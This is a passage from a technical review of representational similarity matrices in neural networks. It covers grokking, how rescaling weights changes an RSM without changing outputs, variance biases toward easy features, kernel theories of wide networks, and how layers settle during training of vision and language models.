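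*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) shows a similar delay in a trained network. It tracks the effective rank of the hidden weights, a continuous measure of how many directions they use. With large initial weights, the effective rank was still at its maximum of 5 when the network fitted the training data, after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and it fell only after about 10 million. With small initial weights, it fell within the first 1,000 epochs.

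Such late changes may explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on test data only much later, and quite suddenly. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes that the network first fits the training data with nearly fixed features and generalises once those features change. Its theory uses gradient descent without weight decay, so weight decay is not the only possible cause of grokking.

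In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden layer stays unchanged before grokking begins. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and the parity of three hidden positions in a string of length 40. At each checkpoint, they projected the last hidden layer onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear readout could separate the classes at least half the time. A smaller number means the classes are easier to separate.

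This number fell throughout training. Between 20% and 80% of the total fall for training items, and between 5% and 50% for test items, came before test accuracy started to rise. This rules out a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features are fixed until grokking begins, because the number would then have stayed constant until grokking. However, in some networks about 95% of the fall for test items came after test accuracy started to rise, which is close to what a looser version would predict.

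Chou and colleagues also compared the RSM of the last hidden layer, which is the last layer's part of the NTK, with the similarity matrix of the labels. Before grokking, the RSM matched the labels much better for training items than for test items. The gap was largest around when training accuracy reached 100% and closed as test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in networks that generalised without delay. An RSM computed only on training items can therefore match the labels well long before the network generalises, which is a good reason to choose probe items from outside the training data.

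Large initial weights can also make a representation worse. Chou and colleagues re-examined a well-known case of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The setup multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, the classes in the hidden layer became harder to separate, and a new linear classifier trained on the hidden activity became less accurate. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, although a much simpler method reaches nearly 98% on MNIST. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, test accuracy no longer rose late and the representation no longer worsened early in training. Because both conditions changed together, this comparison can't show how much of the decline the large weights caused.

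## Why networks with the same outputs can have different matrices

A network trained from large initial weights can produce correct outputs even though its RSM has little to do with the task. Changing the weights of a trained linear network so that the changes cancel out before the output can create a similar mismatch without further training.

Let G be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit. Replace W1 with G W1 and W2 with W2 G^−1. The output for an input x is then

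W2 G^−1 G W1 x = W2 W1 x,

the same as before. The hidden activity changes from H to GH, so the RSM becomes

H^T G^T G H.

If G is a rotation or a reflection, G^T G = I and the RSM stays the same. But G can also stretch some directions of the hidden layer and shrink others, which changes the similarities.

### Three matrices for one function

The network that learned the properties of the canary, salmon, oak and rose from small initial weights can be rescaled without changing its outputs. Multiplying the hidden amplitude of its animal–plant mode by √10 and dividing the second layer's weights for that mode by √10 raises the mode's strength in the RSM tenfold. Dividing the amplitude and multiplying the weights by √10 instead lowers it tenfold.

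| Hidden amplitude of the animal–plant mode | Strength in the RSM | Cosine within a kingdom | Cosine across kingdoms | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by √10 | 17.32 | 0.82 | −0.67 | 26.8 |
| As trained | 1.73 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 12.8 |
| Divided by √10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 26.8 |

All three networks give identical outputs for all four items, but in the last one, the canary's hidden pattern is more similar to the oak's than to the salmon's. The RSA correlation between this network's matrix and the original is −1, and the CKA between the two altered networks is 0.20.

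Many other changes to the hidden patterns could leave the outputs the same, because the second layer can map any four linearly independent hidden patterns to any targets. Networks with the same RSM can also have different outputs. For example, swapping the output weights for "moves" and "has roots" would make the network attribute movement to plants and roots to animals without changing its RSM.

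The three networks would generalise differently if we taught them a new property of the canary, because the cosines determine how far each network extends the property to the other items. The network in the first row would extend it to the salmon with a strength of 0.82, while the one in the last row would extend it more to the oak (0.51) than to the salmon (0.17). So the RSM contains information about future generalisation that the current outputs don't.

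### Why small initial weights lead to the same matrix

The last column of the table explains why trained networks often agree anyway. A mode with strengths a in W1^T W1 and b in W2 W2^T contributes a + b to the sum of squared weights. Since ab = s² after learning, this contribution is

a + s²/a,

which is smallest when a = s. For the animal–plant mode it is 3.5 in the original network and 17.5 in the two altered ones. The smallest weights that solve the task therefore fix the strength of every mode in the RSM. They leave only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer undetermined, which doesn't affect the RSM.

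Saxe and colleagues conclude from this that two linear networks that learn the same task with the smallest possible weights must have identical RSMs, even if their individual units differ. They trained two networks from small random weights, which bring training close to the smallest-weight solution, and two from large ones. The units responded differently across all four networks. The two with small initial weights still had nearly identical RSMs, while the two with large initial weights had different RSMs even though they computed the same function.

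Neuroscientists have found similar matrices in the visual areas of different people, and even between people and monkeys. Saxe and colleagues suggest that these brains may all have reached near-optimal solutions with weak synapses, but they stress that the similarity doesn't prove it.

### Four classes of solution

The original proof assumed white inputs, equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and a task of full rank. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, drop these assumptions and describe every two-layer linear network that fits its training data as well as possible. They require only that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. They distinguish four classes by what a network minimises in addition to the training error:

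| Class | Also minimises | RSM of the training items |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W2 W1‖² | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W1 X‖² + ‖W2‖² | (Ŷ^T Ŷ)^(1/2) |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | X^T V S V^T X |

Here Ŷ holds the network's outputs for the training items, the exponent 1/2 means the matrix square root, and U S V^T is the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to targets.

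The classes differ in how they treat input directions that the task doesn't need. Suppose a network has to name the animal in a photograph, and background brightness varies but is irrelevant. A general linear solution can represent brightness in the hidden layer as long as the second layer cancels it. It can also respond in any way to input directions that never occur in the training data. A least-squares solution produces no output for those unseen directions, but its hidden layer can still respond to them and to background brightness. In both cases the RSM depends on which weights the network has, so Braun and colleagues call these representations "task-agnostic".

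A minimum representation-norm solution keeps the irrelevant brightness out of the hidden layer, and a minimum weight-norm solution also has no weights for unseen directions. For both kinds of solution, the training data completely determine the RSM, which makes these representations "task-specific".

But the RSMs of the two minimum-norm solutions can differ. When the four items have the correlated inputs from the earlier example, in which items of the same kingdom look alike, the minimum representation-norm solution has hidden cosines of 0.37 within a kingdom and 0.14 across. These are the same as with one-hot inputs, because its RSM depends only on the outputs. The minimum weight-norm solution has cosines of 0.58 and 0.17, because its RSM also reflects the similarity of the inputs. With white inputs, the two matrices agree up to a constant factor.

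Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom the less constrained classes allow, using a semantic task with 16 items and 16 hidden units. They found weights that solve the task and for which the 16-by-16 table of hidden activations forms a picture of an elephant. The resulting RSM was highly structured, but that structure was unrelated to the hierarchy of the items.

### Random walks among solutions

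Braun and colleagues then tested how this freedom affects common comparisons. Their networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and learned random targets for 4 items. To move among the least-squares solutions, they repeatedly nudged the weights at random and used gradient descent to return to a solution. To move within each of the two minimum-norm classes, they randomly rotated the hidden layer.

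The RSA correlation fluctuated unpredictably along the walk when a comparison involved a least-squares solution, even if both networks computed the same function. It stayed constant between networks from the minimum-norm classes, but it was below 1 when the two came from different minimum-norm classes, even if they computed the same function.

Four items have only six pairwise distances, so large fluctuations are easy to produce. The simulation shows that RSA can fail in this way, but not how badly it would fail with hundreds of items. Braun and colleagues also caution that the exact results depend on the task and settings.

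They found a related problem with linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Predictivity depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks well, even ones that computed a different function, while minimum-norm solutions predicted least-squares ones poorly.

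This happens because the hidden activity of a least-squares solution can span four dimensions here, one per item, while that of a minimum-norm solution spans only the two that the outputs need. Four independent patterns are enough to fit any values for four items. Braun and colleagues also computed the scores on the same items they used for the regression, which is a less demanding test than using new items.

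### Reshaping a ReLU network

With nonlinear units, most choices of G change the output, because the nonlinear function sits between G and G^−1 and prevents them from cancelling. But some changes to the hidden layer still leave the output exactly the same. If we multiply the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number α, its activation is multiplied by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α restores the output. For items a and b from the report's first example, scaling the third unit by 10 gives the patterns (2, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). This raises their cosine from 0.32 to 0.98, while dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 10 keeps the output the same.

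You can also keep the outputs the same while adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones, or while duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues showed that changes of this kind can give a trained network a task-agnostic RSM without altering its function.

They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from small weights. After training, its RSM grouped the digits by class. They then optimised the weights so that the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring that the predicted digit stay the same for every image in the training set. This requirement is weaker than keeping the outputs identical, because the scores for the ten digits could change as long as the highest one stayed highest. But it does ensure that training accuracy stays the same.

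### Which kinds of noise favour a task-shaped matrix

Networks often end up with a matrix that reflects the task, even though many others are possible. To explain this, Braun and colleagues considered three possible advantages of such a matrix: better performance on other data, robustness to noisy inputs and robustness to noisy weights. For linear networks, only robustness to noisy weights favoured it.

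Performance on new data depends only on the product W2 W1, which the change from W1 to G W1 and from W2 to W2 G^−1 leaves alone. Noise in the inputs also passes through this product. If each input unit receives independent noise with variance σ², the average squared error of the output increases by

σ² ‖W2 W1‖².

In the four-item example, this error is 12σ² for all three networks in the table. Least-squares solutions minimise it, but they can have almost any RSM.

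Noise in the weights disturbs each layer separately. An error in W2 acts on the hidden activity, so it does more damage if the hidden patterns are long. An error in W1 passes through W2, so it does more damage if the weights of W2 are large. Scaling the noise in the two layers so that both count equally, Braun and colleagues show that the expected extra error is proportional to

‖W1 X‖² + ‖W2‖²,

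plus a constant. This is exactly the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. With the one-hot inputs of the example, it equals the sum of squared weights, so the noise adds about twice as much error to the two altered networks as to the original one, not counting the constant. A different balance of noise between the layers would multiply the best RSM by a constant factor, without changing its cosines.

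These cases don't include noise in the hidden activity itself, which is common in brains. Such noise would add error in proportion to ‖W2‖², so making the hidden patterns ever larger would keep reducing the error. But if activity is also penalised in proportion to ‖W1 X‖², the best solution is again the minimum representation-norm one, up to scale.

Braun and colleagues also tested how noise affects ReLU networks, comparing eight networks trained on MNIST with altered copies that had the same outputs. Noise in the weights harmed copies with rescaled, added or duplicated units more than the originals. Of these, the copies with duplicated units were harmed least, because the noise in the two duplicates partly averages out. Noise in the inputs harmed only copies with extra weights for directions absent from the training images. These results agree with the linear theory, but the tests covered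 only a few hand-made alternatives to the trained networks.

### Useful features with little variance

A matrix can also mislead because it weights features by how much they change the activity, rather than by how much the network's outputs depend on them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs. The network had two equally important outputs. One copied a single input, which is easy to learn. The other indicated whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is much harder. The remaining inputs were noise. Across ten random seeds, the networks learned to compute both features perfectly on new data.

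Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, however, that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. This ratio has a large effect on comparisons. Suppose a layer contains only two independent features, an easy one and a hard one, and the easy one has 10 times the variance. The layer's CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with a layer that contains only the easy feature, and 0.10 with a layer that contains only the hard one. RSA on squared distances gives the same values.

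Lampinen and colleagues found this distortion in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The results were qualitatively similar with Euclidean and cosine distances.

Changes in the RSM during training are also misleading. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, but its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially quickly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving. Someone tracking the RSM would therefore see the easy feature becoming more prominent, with only faint signs of the hard feature that the network was actually learning.

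The network still uses the faint trace of the hard feature. By shifting the hidden activity along the direction associated with each feature, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every item without affecting its answer for the other feature. The hard feature required a smaller shift. When they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still got the easy feature right every time but performed at chance on the hard one.

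Learning order explains part of the gap, since training the hard feature first narrowed it but didn't close it. The other part is that a hard feature can be represented in more ways. For XOR (exactly one of two inputs is on), one hidden layer might detect "at least one" and "both", which gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same pattern. Another might detect "only the first" and "only the second", which gives 01 and 10 patterns at right angles, but gives 00 and 11 the same pattern. The network can compute XOR from either layer, even though neither contains enough information to reconstruct the other.

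The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every combination of the four relevant inputs. This check required knowing in advance which inputs were relevant, which is rarely possible with natural data.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, probably partly because a feature's own variance depends on how often it appears. A feature present in 10% of items has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them, so it explains less variance even if it shifts the activity by the same amount.

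Networks do not always represent easy features more strongly. In one experiment, residual networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate rates of dropout, which randomly silences units, also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that giving all directions equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because most directions in a hidden layer have no effect on the output. In a layer that feeds two output units, at most two directions can affect the output. Variance also affects later learning. When both features were highly predictive of a label, a new classifier on top of the hidden layer relied mostly on the easy one.

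### Does training find the solutions with small weights?

The main reply to these results is that training doesn't pick solutions at random. People don't normally train networks to produce contrived patterns such as an elephant, and if gradient descent tends towards small weights, most of the alternative solutions may never occur in practice.

For two-layer linear networks, this reply is well supported. With white inputs, training from very small weights approaches the minimum weight-norm solution. Large random initial weights or a difference in initial scale between the layers lead to other solutions, although weight decay can slowly move the network back toward the minimum-norm one.

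For nonlinear networks the evidence is weaker. Braun and colleagues cite work on implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to reach certain solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty, and say their results are compatible with it. Their classification makes no assumption about how a network reached its solution, so it can't show which solutions training tends to produce. It also doesn't extend to nonlinear networks, because fully describing the solutions is infeasible even for those with two layers. It is therefore unknown whether small weights would determine a single RSM in nonlinear networks.

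Small weights may not remove the bias towards easy features either, since Lampinen and colleagues report that it generally persists under weight decay. In the linear theory, a minimum representation-norm solution would give two independent outputs of equal size equal variance in the hidden layer. In a deep network, however, computing a hard feature may require larger weights in the earlier layers. The total weights could then be smaller if the network represented the feature weakly and amplified it with the output weights. This would fit the finding that a smaller shift was enough to reverse the network's answer.

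## Computing the matrix in wide nonlinear networks

If a nonlinear layer is wide, we can calculate its RSM without knowing the individual weights, as long as we know the probability distribution they come from.

### From a sum over units to an average over weights

Suppose a hidden unit with incoming weights w responds to an input x with φ(w · x), where φ is the nonlinear function. The RSM entry for two inputs x and x′, divided by the number of hidden units N, is

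Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(w_i · x) φ(w_i · x′), summed over the units i.

If the units' weight vectors are independent draws from one distribution, this average approaches the expected value of φ(w · x) φ(w · x′) as N grows. Two wide layers with the same weight distribution therefore have nearly the same RSM, even if no unit in one layer resembles any unit in the other.

For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, the expected value has a simple formula, the arc-cosine kernel, which goes back to work by Cho and Saul in 2009. If all weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and θ is the angle between the inputs, the cosine between the hidden patterns is

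κ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, opposite inputs 0, and inputs at right angles 1/π, or 0.32. The value for right angles is above zero because ReLU activations are never negative and a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. The formula is accurate only when the layer is fairly wide. For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, the expected value of Φ is 0.159, with a standard deviation of 0.047 for 100 units and 0.005 for 10,000.

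Training changes the weights, and with them their covariance C, which we can estimate by W^T W / N. A Gaussian weight vector with covariance C responds to x just as one with independent weights responds to C^(1/2) x. The formula therefore still holds if we calculate the angle from

cos θ = x^T C x′ / √(x^T C x · x′^T C x′).

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine between the hidden patterns is 0.32 when the covariance C is the identity. If C gains a component of strength 2 along the sum of the inputs, its diagonal entries become 2 and its off-diagonal entries become 1. Then cos θ is 0.5, θ is 60 degrees, and the cosine between the hidden patterns rises to 0.61. If the component lies along the difference of the inputs instead, the cosine between the hidden patterns falls from 0.32 to 0.11. A linear layer would give cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 in these two cases.

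For further layers, we apply the formula again, with the hidden patterns of the layer below as inputs. This table assumes that all layers above the first have independent random weights:

| Hidden layer | First layer untrained | First layer with the component along the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Similarity rises with depth even in an untrained network, so a high cosine in a deep ReLU layer is not evidence of learning. The effect of the learned component also fades from layer to layer, because random layers push all cosines towards 1.

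### When the covariance is enough

With linear units, the expected value is x^T C x′ for any weight distribution. With nonlinear units, distributions with the same covariance can produce different RSMs. All three distributions below have the identity as their covariance, and the inputs are again (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Weights of each ReLU unit | Cosine |
|---|---|
| One weight of √2 or −√2, the other zero | 0 |
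| Two independent Gaussian weights | 0.32 |
| Two independent weights of 1 or −1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, each unit responds to only one of the two inputs. W^T W is the same for this layer and the other two.

The covariance can also be enough when the weights aren't Gaussian, because a sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian. If a unit has hundreds of independent incoming weights and the input isn't concentrated on a few of them, the exact distribution of each weight hardly matters. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks of width 2,000, some with Gaussian initial weights and others with initial weights of 1 or −1, and found no substantial differences between the trained networks' similarity matrices.

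### Drawing new weights for a trained network

Trained weights are not independent draws from a distribution that we chose, so we have to test whether the averaging argument applies to them. Deeper layers add another difficulty, because the second layer's weights fit the particular units of the first and would be useless on top of another network's first layer.

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose that this dependence amounts to a rotation. If two wide networks have the same RSM, their hidden patterns differ only by a rotation. The "rainbow" model assumes that the weights of the next layer differ by the same rotation, and that the units in a layer are independent draws once the layers below are fixed. Guth and colleagues prove that each layer's RSM then approaches a fixed limit as the network gets wider. In the Gaussian version of the model,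 the weight covariances determine these limits.

In one experiment, image classifiers were trained over a 64-fold range of widths, and the activations of each layer were rotated to match those of a wide reference network. On CIFAR-10, wider networks matched the reference better in every layer. The same was true of most layers in residual networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But in the last few layers, the remaining error was about as large as the activations, even at the greatest width.

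As a stricter test, Guth and colleagues discarded the trained weights and drew new ones. They measured the covariance in each layer of a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers, drew Gaussian weights with these covariances, and rotated each layer to fit the one below:

| Network (largest width) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| New weights drawn from the covariances | 85% |
| The same, with a retrained final classifier | 89% |

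So the covariances preserve most of what the network learned. The accuracy itself is less remarkable, since Guth and colleagues cite a method with a fixed similarity function that reaches 90% without learning any features, though most such methods stay below 83%.

Training also amplified the variance of the weights along certain directions, beginning with those that ended up strongest, and left the units' positions relative to one another almost unchanged. At any time, the weights were roughly the initial random matrix multiplied by C^(1/2). A smaller network with three hidden layers kept its accuracy with about 30 of its 128 directions. The amplification resembles the growth of modes from small weights in linear networks, although the networks here were nonlinear and started from ordinary random weights.

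Caution is needed mainly because these CIFAR-10 networks have fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine their outputs. According to Guth and colleagues, a single Gaussian distribution could not produce the oriented filters that ordinary image networks learn. The Gaussian model also became less accurate in narrower networks and was inadequate for ImageNet at the widths people use in practice. Many studies have found specialised units in ImageNet networks, and a covariance does not capture such units.

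### What determines the learned covariance

The rainbow model takes the covariances from a trained network without explaining them. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula for W^T W, which it calls the neural feature matrix. The formula uses the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's input, which measures how strongly the output depends on each input unit. Multiplying the gradient for each training item by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and averaging these matrices over all items gives the average gradient outer product. The neural feature ansatz proposes that W^T W is proportional to this average. If so, training gives large weights to whatever affects the output most.

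Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They subtracted the initial weights before computing W^T W, so the result applies to the change in weights during training, whereas the RSM depends on the complete weights. For four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

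The matrix can reveal what a network relies on. One network was 90.79% accurate at recognising whether a person was wearing lipstick, but the largest entries of its W^T W were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points.

However, a high correlation does not show that two matrices are proportional. In a balanced linear network with L layers of weights, W1^T W1 is the L-th root of P^T P, as shown earlier, and P^T P is the average gradient outer product. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, W1^T W1 is therefore the square root of P^T P, yet the correlation between the entries of the two matrices is 0.97.

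Later work adopted such an exponent. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses a power of 1/2 for networks with one hidden layer. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the exponent is 1/L in balanced linear networks, and that unbalanced ones approach this relation as they train with weight decay. They also construct nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as desired but violate the ansatz, so it does not hold in general.

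Two other papers look for the cause of the correlation. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, trace it to the way gradient descent aligns changes in the weights with the gradients at each layer. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the ansatz with a relation that follows from weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss exactly cancels the pull of weight decay, λW. Multiplying this balance by W^T gives

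W^T W = −(1/(nλ)) Σ g_i h_i^T,

where h_i is the layer's input for item i and g_i is the gradient of that item's loss with respect to h_i. This holds for any weight matrix that the network uses only for multiplication, but it requires weight decay and says nothing about earlier checkpoints.

### A theory of how the matrices move

Predicting the RSM throughout training requires tracking the whole distribution of the units. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) does this with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. The method replaces the interactions among thousands of units with the behaviour of one typical unit, which the others influence only through averages.

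For each hidden layer ℓ, the theory follows two items-by-items matrices. The feature kernel Φ^ℓ is the RSM divided by the number of units. The gradient kernel G^ℓ is the same kind of matrix for gradients. Its entry for two items is the average over units of g_i(x) g_i(x′), where g_i(x), up to a scale factor, is the effect on the output of a small change in the total input to unit i. Together they determine how the output for each item changes:

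df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′) Δ(x′), summed over the training items x′,

K(x, x′) = Σ G^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) Φ^ℓ(x, x′), summed over the layers ℓ.

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). With squared error, Δ(x′) is the target for x′ minus the current output. Layer 0 is the input, and every entry of the last gradient kernel is 1.

Whether Φ changes in a very wide network depends on the scale of the output. Bordelon and Pehlevan divide the output by γ√N and multiply the learning rate by γ², so that γ does not affect how fast the loss falls at first. With a larger γ, the hidden layers must change more to produce the same output. For small changes, the relative change in the NTK is proportional to Lγ²/N, where L is the number of hidden layers.

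If γ stays constant while the width grows from 100 to 10,000, the kernels therefore move 100 times less, and in the infinite-width limit they don't move at all. This is lazy learning, which large initial weights also produce. If γ grows in proportion to √N, the kernels still move in that limit, and the constant γ0 = γ/√N controls how rich learning is.

A linear network with one hidden layer and unrelated inputs is simple enough to solve by hand. Its RSM grows only along the target vector y, where its strength rises from 1 to √(1 + γ0² ‖y‖²). This has the same form as the formula √(a² + s²) for random initial weights. If two inputs have the same target and y has length 1, the final cosine between their hidden patterns is 0.002 for γ0 = 0.1, 0.17 for γ0 = 1 and 0.82 for γ0 = 10.

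For nonlinear networks, the calculation goes in circles until it settles:

1. Guess Φ and G for every pair of items and every pair of time points.
2. Use them to calculate the outputs and errors over time.
3. Draw many sample units for each layer. Each gets a random Gaussian input from the layer below, with covariance Φ, and a random Gaussian gradient from the layer above, with covariance G.
4. Calculate how learning changes each sample unit over time. These changes are proportional to γ0.
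5. Average over the sample units to get new estimates of Φ and G, blend them with the old ones, and return to step 2.

About 15 rounds are usually enough for a network with three hidden layers. At γ0 = 0, step 4 changes nothing, the inputs to the units stay Gaussian, and the result for ReLU units is the arc-cosine kernel. At large γ0, their distribution becomes asymmetric with heavy tails, as Bordelon and Pehlevan also found in a trained ReLU network of width 2,000. In such networks, covariances alone will not give the right RSM.

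### Comparison with trained networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan's main test used a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 tanh units, trained on ten examples. They describe the examples as CIFAR-10 images, while the later review by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describes them as synthetic data with random labels. The theory matched the loss curves, the distribution of the units' inputs before and after training, and both sets of kernels. The final RSMs had two blocks, one for each class.

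They also varied the width, repeating the experiment ten times at each one. The cosine between the predicted and measured kernels was close to 1 at widths of about 500 and above. In narrower networks, the predicted feature kernels were least accurate in the later layers and the predicted gradient kernels in the early ones, because random deviations accumulate in the direction the signal travels.

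A more realistic test used convolutional networks trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. Calculating the full theory would have taken too much computation, but it predicts that networks with the same γ0 behave alike once they are wide enough. As predicted, networks with 250 and 500 channels had very similar loss curves, and their last-layer RSMs changed similarly. At higher γ0, training was faster and the RSM aligned more closely with the labels. But in a deeper version, the final test accuracy hardly depended on γ0, so a larger change in the RSM did not mean better generalisation.

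Simpler approximations were less accurate. One assumes that the weights that carry activity forward are independent of the weights that carry gradients back. In a linear network with five hidden layers and γ0 = 1.5, this approximation underestimated how far the feature kernels moved. Radhakrishnan and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof for ReLU networks whose layers above the first are random and untrained. The proof therefore doesn't directly apply to networks whose layers all train together.

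### Why the RSM alone does not predict learning

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use this theory to ask what one would have to measure to predict how a network learns. They call a set of quantities summary statistics of learning if the set is small compared with the number of neurons and has its own equations that predict performance throughout training. The RSMs of a wide network form such a set only together with the gradient kernels and the output errors.

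The linear network with one input and one output shows why. Its output changes at the rate (A + B)(s − P)/τ, where A is the RSM and B is the gradient kernel. Suppose two networks have A = 1 and the same error, but B is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The second network learns five times as fast at that moment. A third network with the same A but no error would not learn.

G also depends on the learning rule. In some models of learning in the brain, approximate gradients travel back through separate connections. For these rules, the relevant matrix compares the approximate gradients with the true ones. According to Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to estimate gradient kernels reliably from recordings.

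Some networks need a different summary from the items-by-items matrix. One example is a network with few hidden units that sees a new random input at every step, with targets from a fixed "teacher" network. Its summary statistics are the inner products between the hidden units' weight vectors, and between those vectors and the teacher's. With 1,000 input dimensions, three hidden units and two teacher units, 18 numbers replace 3,003 weights.

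### Extensions, costs and limits

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) applies the theory to networks that learn one task after another. Learning the first task adds a component to the kernel along that task's targets, and this component grows with γ0. The paper then freezes the kernel and uses it as the similarity function for regression on the second task. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reviews several related theories, including an extension by Bordelon and Pehlevan to finite widths, and concludes that much simpler models can still capture how kernels change and align with the targets. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that the mean-field equations agree with the infinite-width limits derived using Tensor Programs, a separate mathematical framework.

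The running time of the full calculation grows as P³T³ for P examples and T time points, compared with PN²T for training a network of width N. Ignoring constant factors, with 10 examples, 100 time points and a width of 2,500, the calculation takes about 1 billion operations and training the network takes about 6 billion. With 100 examples, the calculation takes 1,000 billion and training takes about 60 billion. Simulating a wide network is therefore often the less computationally demanding way to obtain the RSM.

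Bordelon and Pehlevan also say that their derivation is not fully rigorous and assumes the numbers of examples and training steps stay fixed as the width grows. The theory may fail if the number of examples is comparable to the width, or if training time grows with the logarithm of the width. Large networks typically train on far more examples than they have units in a layer, so the close match on ten examples is weak evidence that the theory holds for them.

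## What the matrices show during the training of vision and language models

For large networks, researchers measure the matrices at checkpoints instead of calculating them, and usually plot each layer's similarity to its own final state. Each curve always ends at 1, so the useful information is how early it gets close to 1 and whether some layers get there before others.

### Lower layers settle first in image networks

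In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer at many points during training with every layer of the finished network. Their measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, keeps the directions that account for 99% of each layer's variance, finds the combinations of these directions that correlate most strongly between the two layers, and averages the correlations. Unlike CKA, it gives the same result however the kept directions are stretched.

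Layers near the input approached their final state before higher layers, except for the very top ones. Raghu and colleagues turned this into a training method, Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer after a fraction of training equal to its relative depth. In a ten-layer network, layer 3 would stop changing after 30% of training. The method saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

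The freezing experiment is better evidence than the similarity plot. The plot shows that the lower layers stopped changing much, while freezing them shows that accuracy didn't depend on any small changes they would still have made. Showing that the order matters would also require freezing the layers in a different order.

Some of this order follows from how networks are built. The lowest layer receives the same images throughout training, so it can settle at any time. A higher layer can hardly settle while the layers below keep changing its input. The top layers may be an exception because the labels determine which distinctions they have to make.

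Research on transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for another, is consistent with this bottom-up order. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that the benefits of transfer are concentrated in the lower layers. Later work with CKA also found the bottom-up order in language models, although the timing varies a lot.

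### Comparing word embeddings with linguistic hypotheses

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table of embeddings. Training adjusts this table along with the other weights. The vocabulary can be the probe set, so researchers don't have to choose texts. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used the vocabulary this way for 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, two models with public checkpoints and about 12 and 7 billion weights.

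Researchers compared each checkpoint's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) with matrices that express a linguistic hypothesis. For parts of speech, for example, the hypothesis matrix has a distance of 0 between two nouns and 1 between a noun and a verb. They calculated the RDMs using Spearman distance, which compares the ranks of the coordinates in two vectors. Earlier work had found that a few oversized coordinates can distort other distances even though they have little effect on a model's behaviour. Here, however, Euclidean and cosine distances gave nearly the same results for word meaning.

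They measured the match between the two matrices with Kendall's tau, which counts how often both put two cells in the same order. Here is an invented example with two nouns and two verbs:

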